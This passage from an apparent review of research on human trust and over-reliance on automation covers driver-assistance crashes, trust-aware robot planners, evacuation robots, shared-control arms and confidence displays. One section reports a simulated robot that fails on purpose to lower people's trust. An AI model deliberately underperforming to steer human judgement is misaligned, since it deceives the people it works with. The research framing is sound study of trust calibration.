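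Walker and colleagues cite Mueller and colleagues (2022), of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, on the risk that driver assistance leads to misplaced trust and over-reliance. Walker's team also points to crash analyses by NHTSA and the Dutch Safety Board.

As of early December 2026, US regulators were still investigating several supervised systems. In July, the Associated Press reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) that NHTSA had stepped up an inquiry covering 3.2 million Teslas. The inquiry began after crashes in fog and other conditions that limit visibility, in which Tesla's self-driving software had not warned drivers that they needed to take over. A separate inquiry, opened in 2025, concerned 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws with the technology in use. NHTSA's records listed 46 special investigations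 over the past decade of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance or self-driving technology. More than a dozen of those crashes involved at least one death.

Temporal specificity is hard to achieve in conditions such as fog, because the car's behaviour may not show that its cameras are detecting less. Without an alert, the driver has to know that fog affects the system and how much fog is too much.

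In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot, comma.ai's driver assistance software, over five crashes. According to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026), the crashes killed three people and injured 11 others, and all five involved stopped vehicles. They closely resemble the Swedish experiment, in which drivers also had trouble with stationary objects. But the experiment can't establish what the drivers in these crashes saw, expected or did.

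Then in November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further US deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on. Redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about these crashes. Even if a system was on, it may not have failed, and the driver may not have trusted it too much.

Surveys that rely on drivers' own accounts can wrongly count a crash as a failure of automation. The Associated Press reported that in June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed, which suggests that the software was not to blame.

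Crash counts also leave out the times when supervision worked. Dnistran reported in December 2026, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, that drivers had covered a billion miles hands-free in five years. Over so many miles, even a rare misjudgement would produce some crashes. To estimate how often drivers over-rely on such a system, researchers would need to know how many hazards it missed and how many of those the driver caught.

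### Expectations carried from one capability to another

Drivers who had crashed on the test track commonly gave the researchers two reasons for having trusted the car. Some had expected it to handle the situation, and others had felt safe during the drive, which a few attributed to how well it had kept its lane and distance. One participant said that it had braked for the car in front throughout the drive. This participant's trust lacked functional specificity, because the driver had applied accurate evidence about following a moving vehicle to a stationary object, which the car could not detect.

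A failure may carry over less readily than a success. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the 16 drivers met the rubbish bag. Six of them did not intervene. The drift clearly showed that the car could fail, yet five of the 16 then hit the bag, much the same proportion as in the groups that had seen no drift. Perhaps they treated the drift as a steering fault that had no bearing on obstacles. Their trust may also have recovered by then, as drivers' trust did within one manoeuvre in the simulator study *The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019).

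The delegation experiment gives reason to expect such errors in other tasks too, because people's confidence in the AI carried over between tasks as different as grammar, trips and pictures. Two functions of the same car look far more alike than those tasks do, so a driver has better grounds for generalising between them and may do so even more. Some generalising is sensible, since a car that brakes smoothly for traffic probably has working brakes, even if it can't detect everything it should brake for.

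In cars that talk, conversation is another capability from which people might generalise. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, published in October 2026, notes that a conversational system can offer route advice, explain hazards and help with control through the same voice. This makes it harder to tell these capabilities apart. A driver might reasonably trust the system's directions and then, because the voice is the same, trust it to handle roadworks. The paper treats this as a mechanism to investigate, not an established effect of fluent speech.

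The paper proposes varying the quality of a car's advice and the quality of its driving separately, while keeping the presentation similar. One group might get good directions from a car that drives badly, and another might get bad directions from a car that drives well. If advice affects trust in the driving, the first group should watch the road too little and the second should take over too often. The paper recommends measuring this behavior repeatedly over time, rather than asking people whether they liked the system. Software updates make repetition more important, because they can change how well a car drives without changing its voice or manner.

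Conversation could also lead the car to misjudge whether the driver is ready. In the paper's example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood which lane is closed, or may only have looked up because the car asked. The car could check by asking which lane is open, but answering takes attention and time that the driver may need for steering.

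## Relying on assistive and collaborative robots

A robot that helps with physical work changes the objects around it, which affects what the person can do next. In a photograph experiment, the next picture is the same even if the person misses a wrong label, but a person who lets a robot drop a wine glass has to sweep up before the work can continue. Robot errors also differ in severity, since a dropped water bottle hardly matters, whereas every missed error in Warmsley and colleagues' image experiment carried the same 100-point penalty.

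People and robots can also divide the work in ways that labelling doesn't allow. *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* compares two arrangements for handling objects at a distance. In one, the person makes the large arm movements and the robot makes the precise ones. In the other, the robot makes both and the person supervises. Many assistive arms instead blend the person's commands with the robot's from moment to moment.

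Whether trust in robots works like trust in other automation is partly an open question. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined correlations from ten papers. Trust correlated moderately with the robot's performance (0.34) and only weakly with characteristics of the person (0.09) or the surroundings (0.11). This agrees with the image experiments, where a classifier's accuracy strongly affected trust. But Hancock and colleagues noted that few if any studies had compared robots directly with other automation.

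*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) compares physical help with information from the same robot. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that either delivered foam bricks for a wall or counted the bricks left in storage. Trust fell sharply after a failure in both tasks. After the robot apologised, people regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. The similarity suggests that physical help doesn't by itself change how trust falls and recovers, although a missing foam brick is a very mild failure.

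### A robot that estimates trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned a robot's actions using an estimate of how much the person trusted it. A person and a robot arm had to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person either let it go ahead or stepped in and picked up the object. The researchers gave each outcome a score:

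| | Water bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of success that justifies leaving it to the robot | Any | Above 67% | Above 75% |

The last row follows from the scores. If the robot's chance of success with the glass is *p*, leaving the glass to it earns an average of 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. In Warmsley and colleagues' experiment, the threshold was 50% for every picture. With the robot, someone who thinks it succeeds 70% of the time should let it take the bottles and the can but not the glass.

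The robot can't observe trust directly, so Chen and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Its parts are:

| Part | In the table-clearing task |
|---|---|
| State | The objects left on the table, which are visible, and the person's trust from 1 to 7, which is hidden |
| Action | The object the robot reaches for next |
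| Observation | Whether the person steps in and, if not, whether the robot succeeds |
| Reward | The points in the table above |

On each turn, the planner has a probability for each level of trust. It picks the object that gives the best expected total over the rest of the task, even if another object would score more now. The person's response then changes the probabilities, because people who step in are more likely to have low trust. The planner also allows for the effect of the outcome on trust:

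next trust = *A* × current trust + *B* + random variation

*A* and *B* have separate values for each outcome. Chen and colleagues estimated them from the ratings of 222 people, who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and failures lowered it more among people who had trusted the robot more. Trust stayed level or fell slightly when people stepped in, since they didn't see whether the robot would have succeeded.

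Two more equations link trust to the person's decision:

belief that the robot will succeed = *S*(*c* × trust + *d*)

chance of leaving it to the robot = *S*(belief × points for success + (1 − belief) × points for failure)

The function *S*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *c* and *d* differ between objects. The second equation gives these chances for two levels of belief, chosen as examples:

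| Belief that the robot will succeed | Leaves the bottle | Leaves the can | Leaves the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Trust therefore matters most for the riskiest object, and the planner also learns most about the person's trust from their response to that object. If the planner starts by considering the two beliefs equally likely, the probability of the higher belief rises from 50% to only 52% when the person leaves the bottle to the robot, compared with 67% for the can and 86% for the glass. However, testing trust with the glass risks losing nine points.

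The data only modestly supported the link between trust and decisions. The model with trust fitted people's choices slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), but it had at least twice as many parameters.

Chen and colleagues then compared their planner with one that ignored trust and started with the glass, the object worth the most. The trust-aware planner took the bottles first and left the glass until last. The robot succeeded every time. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the robot used the trust-aware planner. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, nobody stepped in for the can, and participants stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware planner scored significantly more in both experiments.

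Because the robot never failed, every intervention was under-reliance, and anything that made people less likely to step in would have raised the score. A robot that always started with the safest object, without estimating trust, might have done equally well, but the experiments didn't include one. Average trust also developed similarly under the two planners. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger effect of early successes, which Guo and Yang's model also predicts.

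*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) later applied the same idea to a robot's movements. It treats trust as something that can't be observed directly and infers it from takeovers and how the robot handles incidents.

### When lower trust improves the result

Suppose the robot drops the glass 90% of the time. Leaving the glass to the robot is then worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. Someone who has just watched the robot pick up four other objects perfectly probably won't, because they have come to trust it. That trust helped the team when the robot was reliable, but here it makes a broken glass likely.

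With this failure rate, the planner had the robot reach for the glass first, while people were still likely to stop it. Chen and colleagues then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and reduced the score for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. Now the planner started with the can, which tested the person's trust at moderate risk. If the person stepped in, their trust was probably already low, so the robot did not need to reduce it. If the person left the can to the robot, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass.

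By failing with three bottles, the robot gives up at most 0.9 points. This is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the person leaves the glass to the robot by more than 0.9 / 7.8, or about 12 percentage points. Under the original scoring of one point per bottle, the chance would have to fall by more than 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the planner that maximised the team's score averaged −1.36 points, while the planner that maximised trust averaged −1.65. The robot that failed on purpose was not tested with real people, who might have guessed what it was doing or refused to work with it again.

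The simulation still shows why higher trust is a poor measure of success. In Warmsley and colleagues' experiment, raising trust didn't conflict with reducing missed errors, since trust rose while missed errors fell. Deliberate failure is a crude way to correct trust because it teaches people to distrust the robot with bottles, which it handles well. Chen and colleagues used deliberate failure partly because their robot arm couldn't speak.

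### Early and late failures in robot driving

Munjal Desai and colleagues studied failures over a longer period of continuous work. In a 2012 experiment, people took a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task. They could let the robot drive itself or switch to a shared-driving mode. The robot's reliability dropped early, midway or late in the run.

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) then measured trust both during and after the run. Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in the lecture *Designing Robots for Humans* that the main experiment had 12 participants and that early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from middle or late ones. Ratings collected only at the end can hide this difference. Chen and colleagues summarise Desai's experiments as showing that early failures led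 to dramatically lower trust than later ones.

One measure was the area under the trust curve, which adds up trust over the whole run. Suppose trust starts at 100, falls to 50 when the robot fails and stays there. Average trust over the run is 60 if the failure comes a fifth of the way through, and 90 if it comes four fifths of the way through. A questionnaire at the end would give 50 in both cases. An early failure can therefore look worse on this measure even if it lowers trust no more than a late one. The measure is still useful because an operator who distrusts the robot for most of a run has more chances to take over unnecessarily.

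In Freel and colleagues' image experiment, trust was lowest when a severe error came last. This seems to contradict Desai's result, but the two experiments measured different things because Freel and colleagues collected only one rating, at the end. Both results could therefore hold in either kind of task.

*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* reports that participants in the slalom experiment based their trust in the robot more on their own actions than on its performance. One wouldn't expect this from the image experiments, because participants there could easily tell their own labels from the classifier's. When a person and a robot share the driving and the robot hits an obstacle, it's harder to tell who caused the mistake.

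In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues studied the warnings people heard after the robot took a wrong turn. Only 39 of 400 switches between driving modes followed a warning. Among people who switched after a warning, those who had heard more warnings trusted the robot less (−0.40) but spent more time with it fully in control (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who couldn't separate the robot's failures from their own accepted the easier mode. Leaving the robot in control could also have exposed people to more of its mistakes, and so to more warnings.

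Desai's 2013 work also tested feedback about the robot's confidence with 16 more people. According to Yanco, the feedback didn't change trust, but people chose between driving modes better, switched more often and had a higher workload. Ingram and colleagues' confidence displays didn't change trust either, but they hardly changed people's decisions. The robot result needs a larger test, particularly because participants who got feedback averaged 22 years old and those who didn't averaged 37.

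Failures differ in more than their timing. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) found that the type and sequence of failures, and whether the robot showed awareness of them, also affected how people saw a collaborative robot.

### Following a robot that has got lost

The image experiments suggest that people will stop following a robot after seeing it make obvious mistakes. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found this in a virtual maze. Participants chose whether to have a robot guide them to the exit, then chose again for another maze. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a poor one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Poor guidance reduced self-reported trust by 53%.

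The correlation between trust and the decision to use the robot was 0.745, far above the average of about 0.15 in Patton's review. But the survey asked people whether they had trusted the robot when deciding whether to follow it, which ties the rating to the choice. The test-track drivers' ratings were tied to their choices in a similar way, because they rated their trust after they knew what they had done.

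Robinette and colleagues tried other failures in a pilot study but dropped them because participants couldn't tell that the robot had failed. When the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. The main experiments used failures that people could recognise, so they provide little evidence of how quickly trust falls when failure looks like slow progress.

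A physical experiment at Georgia Tech, described in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), had a very different result. Forty-two volunteers, most of them students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice on the way. For several others, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them to a back exit instead of the marked doorway they had entered through.

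In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it get lost minutes earlier. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 people followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

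Participants in Ingram and colleagues' study could check a label against the picture, but someone in a smoky building can't see whether the back exit is safe. The robot's earlier mistake was also about the way to a meeting room, so people may have thought it irrelevant to finding a fire exit. The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

In most cases the robot pointed to a real exit at the back, and smoke filled the way people had come in, so following it could have been sensible rather than a sign of over-reliance. Walking towards a blocked, dark room is much stronger evidence of excessive trust. Participants may also have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in danger, and the Volvo employees may have made a similar assumption on the test track.

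The contrast between the maze and the building bears directly on whether findings from simple experiments carry over. Wagner, who worked on both experiments, argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency, where people may be tense, confused and quick to react. Wagner wants tests with real robots to support the results of simulations. Still, the maze and the building differed in many ways besides the emotional pressure, so the two experiments don't show which difference mattered.

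### How trust spreads between robot tasks

The lost robot raises the question of how much people infer from one performance about another. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) measured this with 32 people in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. In one set of tasks, a real household robot picked up objects or moved around a room. In the other, a car in virtual reality parked or drove through situations such as junctions and roundabouts.

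Participants first sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty. They then rated their trust in the machine on three of the tasks using a seven-point scale, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and rated the same three again. The failures were mild. The household robot missed the object or went to the wrong place, and the car stopped in the wrong position or drove off the road and stopped.

Trust carried over most between similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in a task of the same type differed from their trust in the observed task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. The driving tasks showed the same pattern. Trust in the other type of task also changed, but less.

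After people watched the car succeed, their trust also carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. Their trust in an easier task differed from their trust in the observed one by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 for a harder task. Someone who sees a car merge in traffic expects it to manage an empty road, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. Soh and colleagues expected distrust to spread more readily to harder tasks, and the results leaned that way but weren't statistically significant. One participant reasoned that a robot that couldn't get around a stationary object couldn't follow a moving one.

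Their main model treats trust as a score for every possible task, not a single number for the machine. It places tasks in a space where similar ones are close together, using the words that describe them. In simplified form, the similarity of two tasks is

similarity = e^(−distance²)

The first success or failure changes each task's score in proportion to that task's similarity to the observed task. The change is 37% as large as for the observed task at a distance of 1, and about 2% as large at a distance of 2.

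The tasks' starting scores can explain why success spreads more easily to simpler tasks, whereas this similarity can't because it is the same in both directions. Suppose an easy task starts at 0.5 and a hard one at −0.5, their distance is 1, and a success adds 1 point to the observed task and 0.37 to the other. Success at the hard task raises it to 0.5 and the easy one to 0.87. Success at the easy task raises it to 1.5 and the hard one to −0.13. If the model converts scores to trust with a standard bell curve, trust in the hard task is 69% after the hard success and 45% after the easy one.

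Soh and colleagues also built a neural network model and a hybrid that combined it with their first model. All three predicted trust for new tasks and new people better than earlier models that gave the whole machine a single trust score. Like those earlier models, a general trust questionnaire did not capture how trust differs between tasks. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in the machine on tasks like the ones people had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust on tasks of another type.

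This is the most direct evidence here that trust transfers between tasks, and it offers a way to measure functional specificity. It also bears on Chen and colleagues' simulated robot, which failed with bottles on purpose, a strategy that would work only if distrust spread to the glass. But participants only watched, so the experiment doesn't show that they would hand over the tasks they said they trusted the machine to do. They also sorted the tasks into groups before rating them, which may have encouraged them to treat each group alike.

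Soh and colleagues ran the same experiment with a household robot and a simulated car and found much the same pattern, which supports generalising findings between those two settings. Neither setting involved labelling images. A person's trust may carry over from a car's parking to its merging, but this does not show that findings from image classification hold for driving. The experiment also did not test whether trust carries over from the household robot to the car, because nobody rated the car after watching the robot.

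### Arms that share control with the user

An assistive arm can have more joints than a joystick can easily control. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes the usual solution, in which software predicts what the user wants and blends its own commands with theirs:

arm movement = (1 − *a*) × user's command + *a* × robot's command

Here *a* is the robot's share of control. Suppose someone moves the joystick towards a cup on the right at 10 cm per second, but the software predicts that they want the bowl on the left. If *a* is 0.5, the arm stops. If *a* is 0.7, it moves towards the bowl at 4 cm per second. Unlike someone checking a label, the user has neither accepted nor replaced the robot's choice, and has to keep pushing the joystick to change the result.

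Researchers can measure reliance on such an arm by letting the user set *a*. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people used a joystick to grasp objects with a robot arm and turned a dial to set how much help they received. A dial can measure degrees of reliance that an on-off switch would miss. But people may turn it down because they want to feel that the movement is their own, even if they trust the robot to do it better.

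*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) recorded how strongly 18 people pushed the joystick, and asked them separately how trustworthy the robot was and how much in control they felt. Separate questions are important because help that makes people trust the robot more could also make them feel less in control. Joystick force alone is ambiguous, since someone may push hard either to correct the arm or to hurry it in the right direction.

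Other experiments vary what the robot does or communicates. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, examined how a robotic arm's autonomy relates to mental effort and trust when people guide it along a path. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* tested brief and detailed feedback, either visual or auditory, with 25 people doing two assistive tasks.

These samples are small, and people who need an assistive arm may behave differently from those who try one for an hour. The 18 participants in the joystick study came from a university campus and averaged 25 years old. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) included an exploratory study with wheelchair users, who engaged strongly with the system. Some participants in the project were apprehensive at first, but all reported feeling confident about safety by the end. However, a user can feel safe with an arm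 without trusting it to do what they want.

Blended control also hides how well the user would do alone, as it did in the penguin game. Someone who can't lift a cup unaided might sensibly use an arm they barely trust, because the alternative may be waiting for a carer or going without a drink.

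## Confidence displays and requests for help in changing conditions

Well-timed requests for help benefited HRL's participants, but each request concerned a single picture that stayed the same while they decided. People have less time to decide when a car enters fog or ice builds up on an aircraft, and the machine has to predict how well it will cope with conditions it hasn't reached yet.

### Predicting whether a plan will succeed

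An image classifier estimates whether one answer is right, but a machine that acts has to estimate whether a series of actions, most of which it hasn't taken yet, will succeed. Small errors in the estimate for each step compound. If a robot has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. At 98% per step, the chance is 36%. Real steps aren't independent, because a robot can correct some mistakes, while others leave it stuck.

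In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) built software agents that make such estimates. Like Warmsley and several colleagues, they worked at HRL. One agent did household tasks in a text-based game, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, a language model wrote five plans for continuing, and a second network scored each plan's chance of success. The agent took the first action of the best plan. In one example, when the agent had already picked up the bowl, two plans to pick it up again scored 0.63 and 0.64, while a plan to take it to the sink scored 0.87.

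The researchers trained the scoring network on 140 tasks and tested it on 134 new ones. At first, its predictions of success or failure were right 60% of the time. The agent succeeded in 84% of its attempts, so predicting success every time would probably have been more accurate. After five practice attempts at each new task, the network's accuracy rose to 85%. A better measure is how often the network scores part of a successful attempt higher than part of a failed one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time, and the network improved from 66% to 93%.

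So the agent became good at judging its chances of success on a new task only after practising that task. Practice is easy in a game, but a car carrying passengers can't make five trial runs at an unfamiliar junction.

Another version controlled a simulated robot arm and predicted whether it would succeed and roughly how soon. Its predictions were 92% accurate on ten new tasks, measured over 20 attempts at each while the agent was still learning. The agent solved seven of the tasks, while a similar agent without self-assessment solved none. Both of Valiente and Pilly's agents used their estimates to choose their actions. No person saw the estimates, so the experiments don't show whether they would help anyone decide when to step in.

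### One request for help in two settings

If a classifier requests help with a picture it would have labelled correctly, the person spends only a few seconds typing a label. Under HRL's scoring, a request was worthwhile whenever the classifier was more likely to be wrong than right. Waiting also didn't help the classifier, because the picture didn't change.

A car collects more information about a hazard as it gets closer, but the driver has less time to respond. At 70 mph, a car covers 31 metres per second and needs about 61 metres to stop under hard braking, so the driver has to brake at least two seconds before impact. If the driver takes 2.4 seconds to respond to a request, the request has to come at least 4.4 seconds before impact. The percentages in this table are invented to show the trade-off.

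| Request comes | Requests that prove necessary | Unneeded requests for each necessary one | Time to spare for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds before impact | 10% | 9 | 5.6 seconds |
| 7 seconds before impact | 33% | 2 | 2.6 seconds |
| 4 seconds before impact | 80% | 0.25 | None; 0.4 seconds too late |

The latest request is the most accurate, but by then the driver can no longer stop in time and can only try to steer around the hazard.

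The severity of crashes is another reason to request help early. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded takeover, and the driver would prevent it by taking over, the car should request help whenever its chance of failing is above about 0.1%. Nearly all requests near that threshold would be unneeded.

This calculation assumes that the driver takes the hundredth request as seriously as the first. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of anaesthesia in which staff thought many of the alarms were false and ignored them. Ignoring false alarms is sensible, but the habit can lead people to ignore a real one.

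Drivers might instead check each request before acting on it, as people in Schuler's meta-analysis tended to do when fewer than about 70% of alarms were true. Someone looking at a photograph has time to check, but a driver in the situation described in the table's middle row can no longer stop after spending three seconds checking.

### Displays that are always on

A display that continuously shows the machine's confidence might avoid some of this problem, because it can warn of trouble early without requiring the person to take over each time.

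Some of the best evidence for such displays comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, asked 30 flight instructors to fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

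Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. In most labelling experiments, people give one final answer per picture, so they can't benefit in this last way. In a control task, confidence information can still help after a wrong decision if there is time to correct it.

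But inaccurate information can do harm. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter et al. gave nine pilots a status display, which describes the situation, nine a command display, which recommends an action, and nine no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in icing conditions. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots with inaccurate displays did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display or when the icing was unfamiliar.

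Sarter and colleagues recommend status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A confidence display is closer to a status display, and a takeover request is closer to a command, so their result gives some reason to show drivers a car's confidence before the car requests a takeover. But the study had only nine pilots per group, and a driver may have less time than a pilot to interpret a status display.

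*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues) tested a confidence display on 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. The drivers searched for targets on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. Fog reduced visibility in stages from about 1,000 metres to 91 metres. The display, which only half the drivers had, showed a heart whose rate rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. The screen also flashed red for half a second at each increase, so the display worked partly as an alert. At the end of the 20-minute drive, in the thickest fog, the car requested a takeover seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

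| | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as the fog thickened | Fell | Stayed about the same |
| Time from the request to the first response | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

Drivers in both groups could see the fog, but only those with the confidence display adjusted their trust in the automation in response to it. In Lee and See's terms, the display gave their trust temporal specificity, meaning that their trust changed as the automation's capability changed.

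The difference in response time could easily be due to chance, so a quicker first response probably doesn't explain the safer takeovers. The drivers with the display seem to have been better prepared. They looked at the road more in the last 40 seconds before the request and had answered more questions about the traffic correctly during an earlier pause. Preparation was especially useful because the car requested the takeover about 220 metres from the stopped vehicle. If that vehicle came into view at 91 metres, drivers had to wait about four seconds to see the reason for the request.

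The display also took attention. Drivers who had it reported more effort, and some disliked having to keep checking it. Shortly before the request, they spent about 12% of the time looking at it. Even when visibility was good, they solved fewer search problems than the other group, so they lost some of the freedom to do other tasks that makes a Level 3 car useful.

Kunze and colleagues describe an earlier, more encouraging experiment in which Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed drivers a car's uncertainty as seven bars on the instrument panel. These drivers looked away from the road for longer and spent more time on other tasks than drivers without the bars, but still took over from the car faster. A display can therefore let people look away more, perhaps by showing them when it is safe. Kunze and colleagues suggest moving the information into peripheral vision so that drivers would not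 have to look directly at it.

Showing people more of a model's workings can also make them worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because of information overload. Wischnewski and colleagues describe this finding from research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

The heartbeat experiment provides good evidence about drivers but little about whether a car can assess its own uncertainty. The researchers set the heart rate directly from the visibility, and the only failure came in the thickest fog, when the display already showed maximum uncertainty. If the car had failed on a clear road, the slow heartbeat would have been falsely reassuring. Sarter and colleagues' results suggest that drivers might then do worse than with no display.

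### Cues that depend on the person's choices

According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, researchers have turned to adaptive systems, which choose when to show information, partly because constant monitoring takes effort. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested such a system with 70 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each of 24 checkpoints, participants chose whether to inspect the picture themselves or let the drone do it.

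The system compares the drone's chance of success with the person's. When someone picks the one less likely to succeed, the system counts the choice as over- or under-reliance. After two mistakes of the same kind within three checkpoints, it shows the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

The drone was right 88% of the time in clear weather but only half the time in a storm. A separate group of 32 people who inspected the same pictures by hand were right 83% of the time in clear weather and 79% in the storm. The weather changed after every eight checkpoints, and all participants could see an indicator of the drone's current reliability throughout. This table shows how often they chose to inspect by hand.

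| Weather and cues | First eight | Next eight | Last eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, storm, clear; no cues | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Clear, storm, clear; cues | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, clear, storm; no cues | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, clear, storm; cues | 45% | 22% | 71% |

When the first storm arrived, people without cues hardly changed their behaviour, although the indicator showed that the drone had become much less reliable. People with cues inspected far more of the pictures themselves. Those who had started in a storm did adjust to the second storm even without cues, so experience can partly replace cues.

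The cues improved accuracy more during the storm than in clear weather. Based on the success rates above, inspecting half the pictures by hand instead of 28% would raise expected accuracy in the storm from 58% to 65%. In clear weather, people and the drone were almost equally good, so correcting under-reliance by reducing manual inspection from 32% to 22% would raise expected accuracy by only half a percentage point, though it would still save people work.

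Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, compared four cues in a similar task with 116 participants: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a written message and a cartoon drone with expressive eyes. The cues appeared only when participants relied too much on the drone. They changed people's choices, while participants without them again stayed with the drone despite a constant reliability indicator. Only one of the groups with cues detected potholes significantly better than the group without them.

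Participants may have followed the cues without changing their opinion of the drone, because with only two options, a warning against one amounts to a recommendation of the other. The system also can't distinguish misplaced trust from misplaced self-confidence, because both can lead to the same choice.

The bigger problem for driving is that the system responds only after repeated mistakes. Participants took about 22 seconds per checkpoint, and a car at 70 mph travels about 700 metres in that time. A driver may have only one chance to correct a mistake. Okamura and Yamada suggest continuously sensing whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, although drivers on the Swedish test track crashed even while holding it.

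### Predicting reliance before a mistake

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tried to act before the person chose wrongly. Their system, Pred-RC, uses the current task and the history of the person's choices, the cues shown and the machine's results. From these, a neural network predicts how likely the person is to use the machine with a cue and without one. The system then shows the cue if

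|*r*₀ − *p*| − |*r*₁ − *p*| > threshold

Here *p* is the machine's chance of success, and *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the person's chances of using the machine without and with the cue. The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its explanation and examples fit this version. In one example, *p* was 85%, *r*₀ was 35% and *r*₁ was 66%. The cue would reduce the gap between reliance and the machine's chance of success from 50 percentage points to 19, so the system showed it. The person then correctly chose the machine.

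Matching the two probabilities is an odd goal, though. If the machine has an 85% chance of success, someone who uses it at random 85% of the time makes the right choice in about 75% of cases, while someone who always uses it does so in 85%. The difference probably mattered little here because most of the machine's estimated chances of success were close to 0 or 100%.

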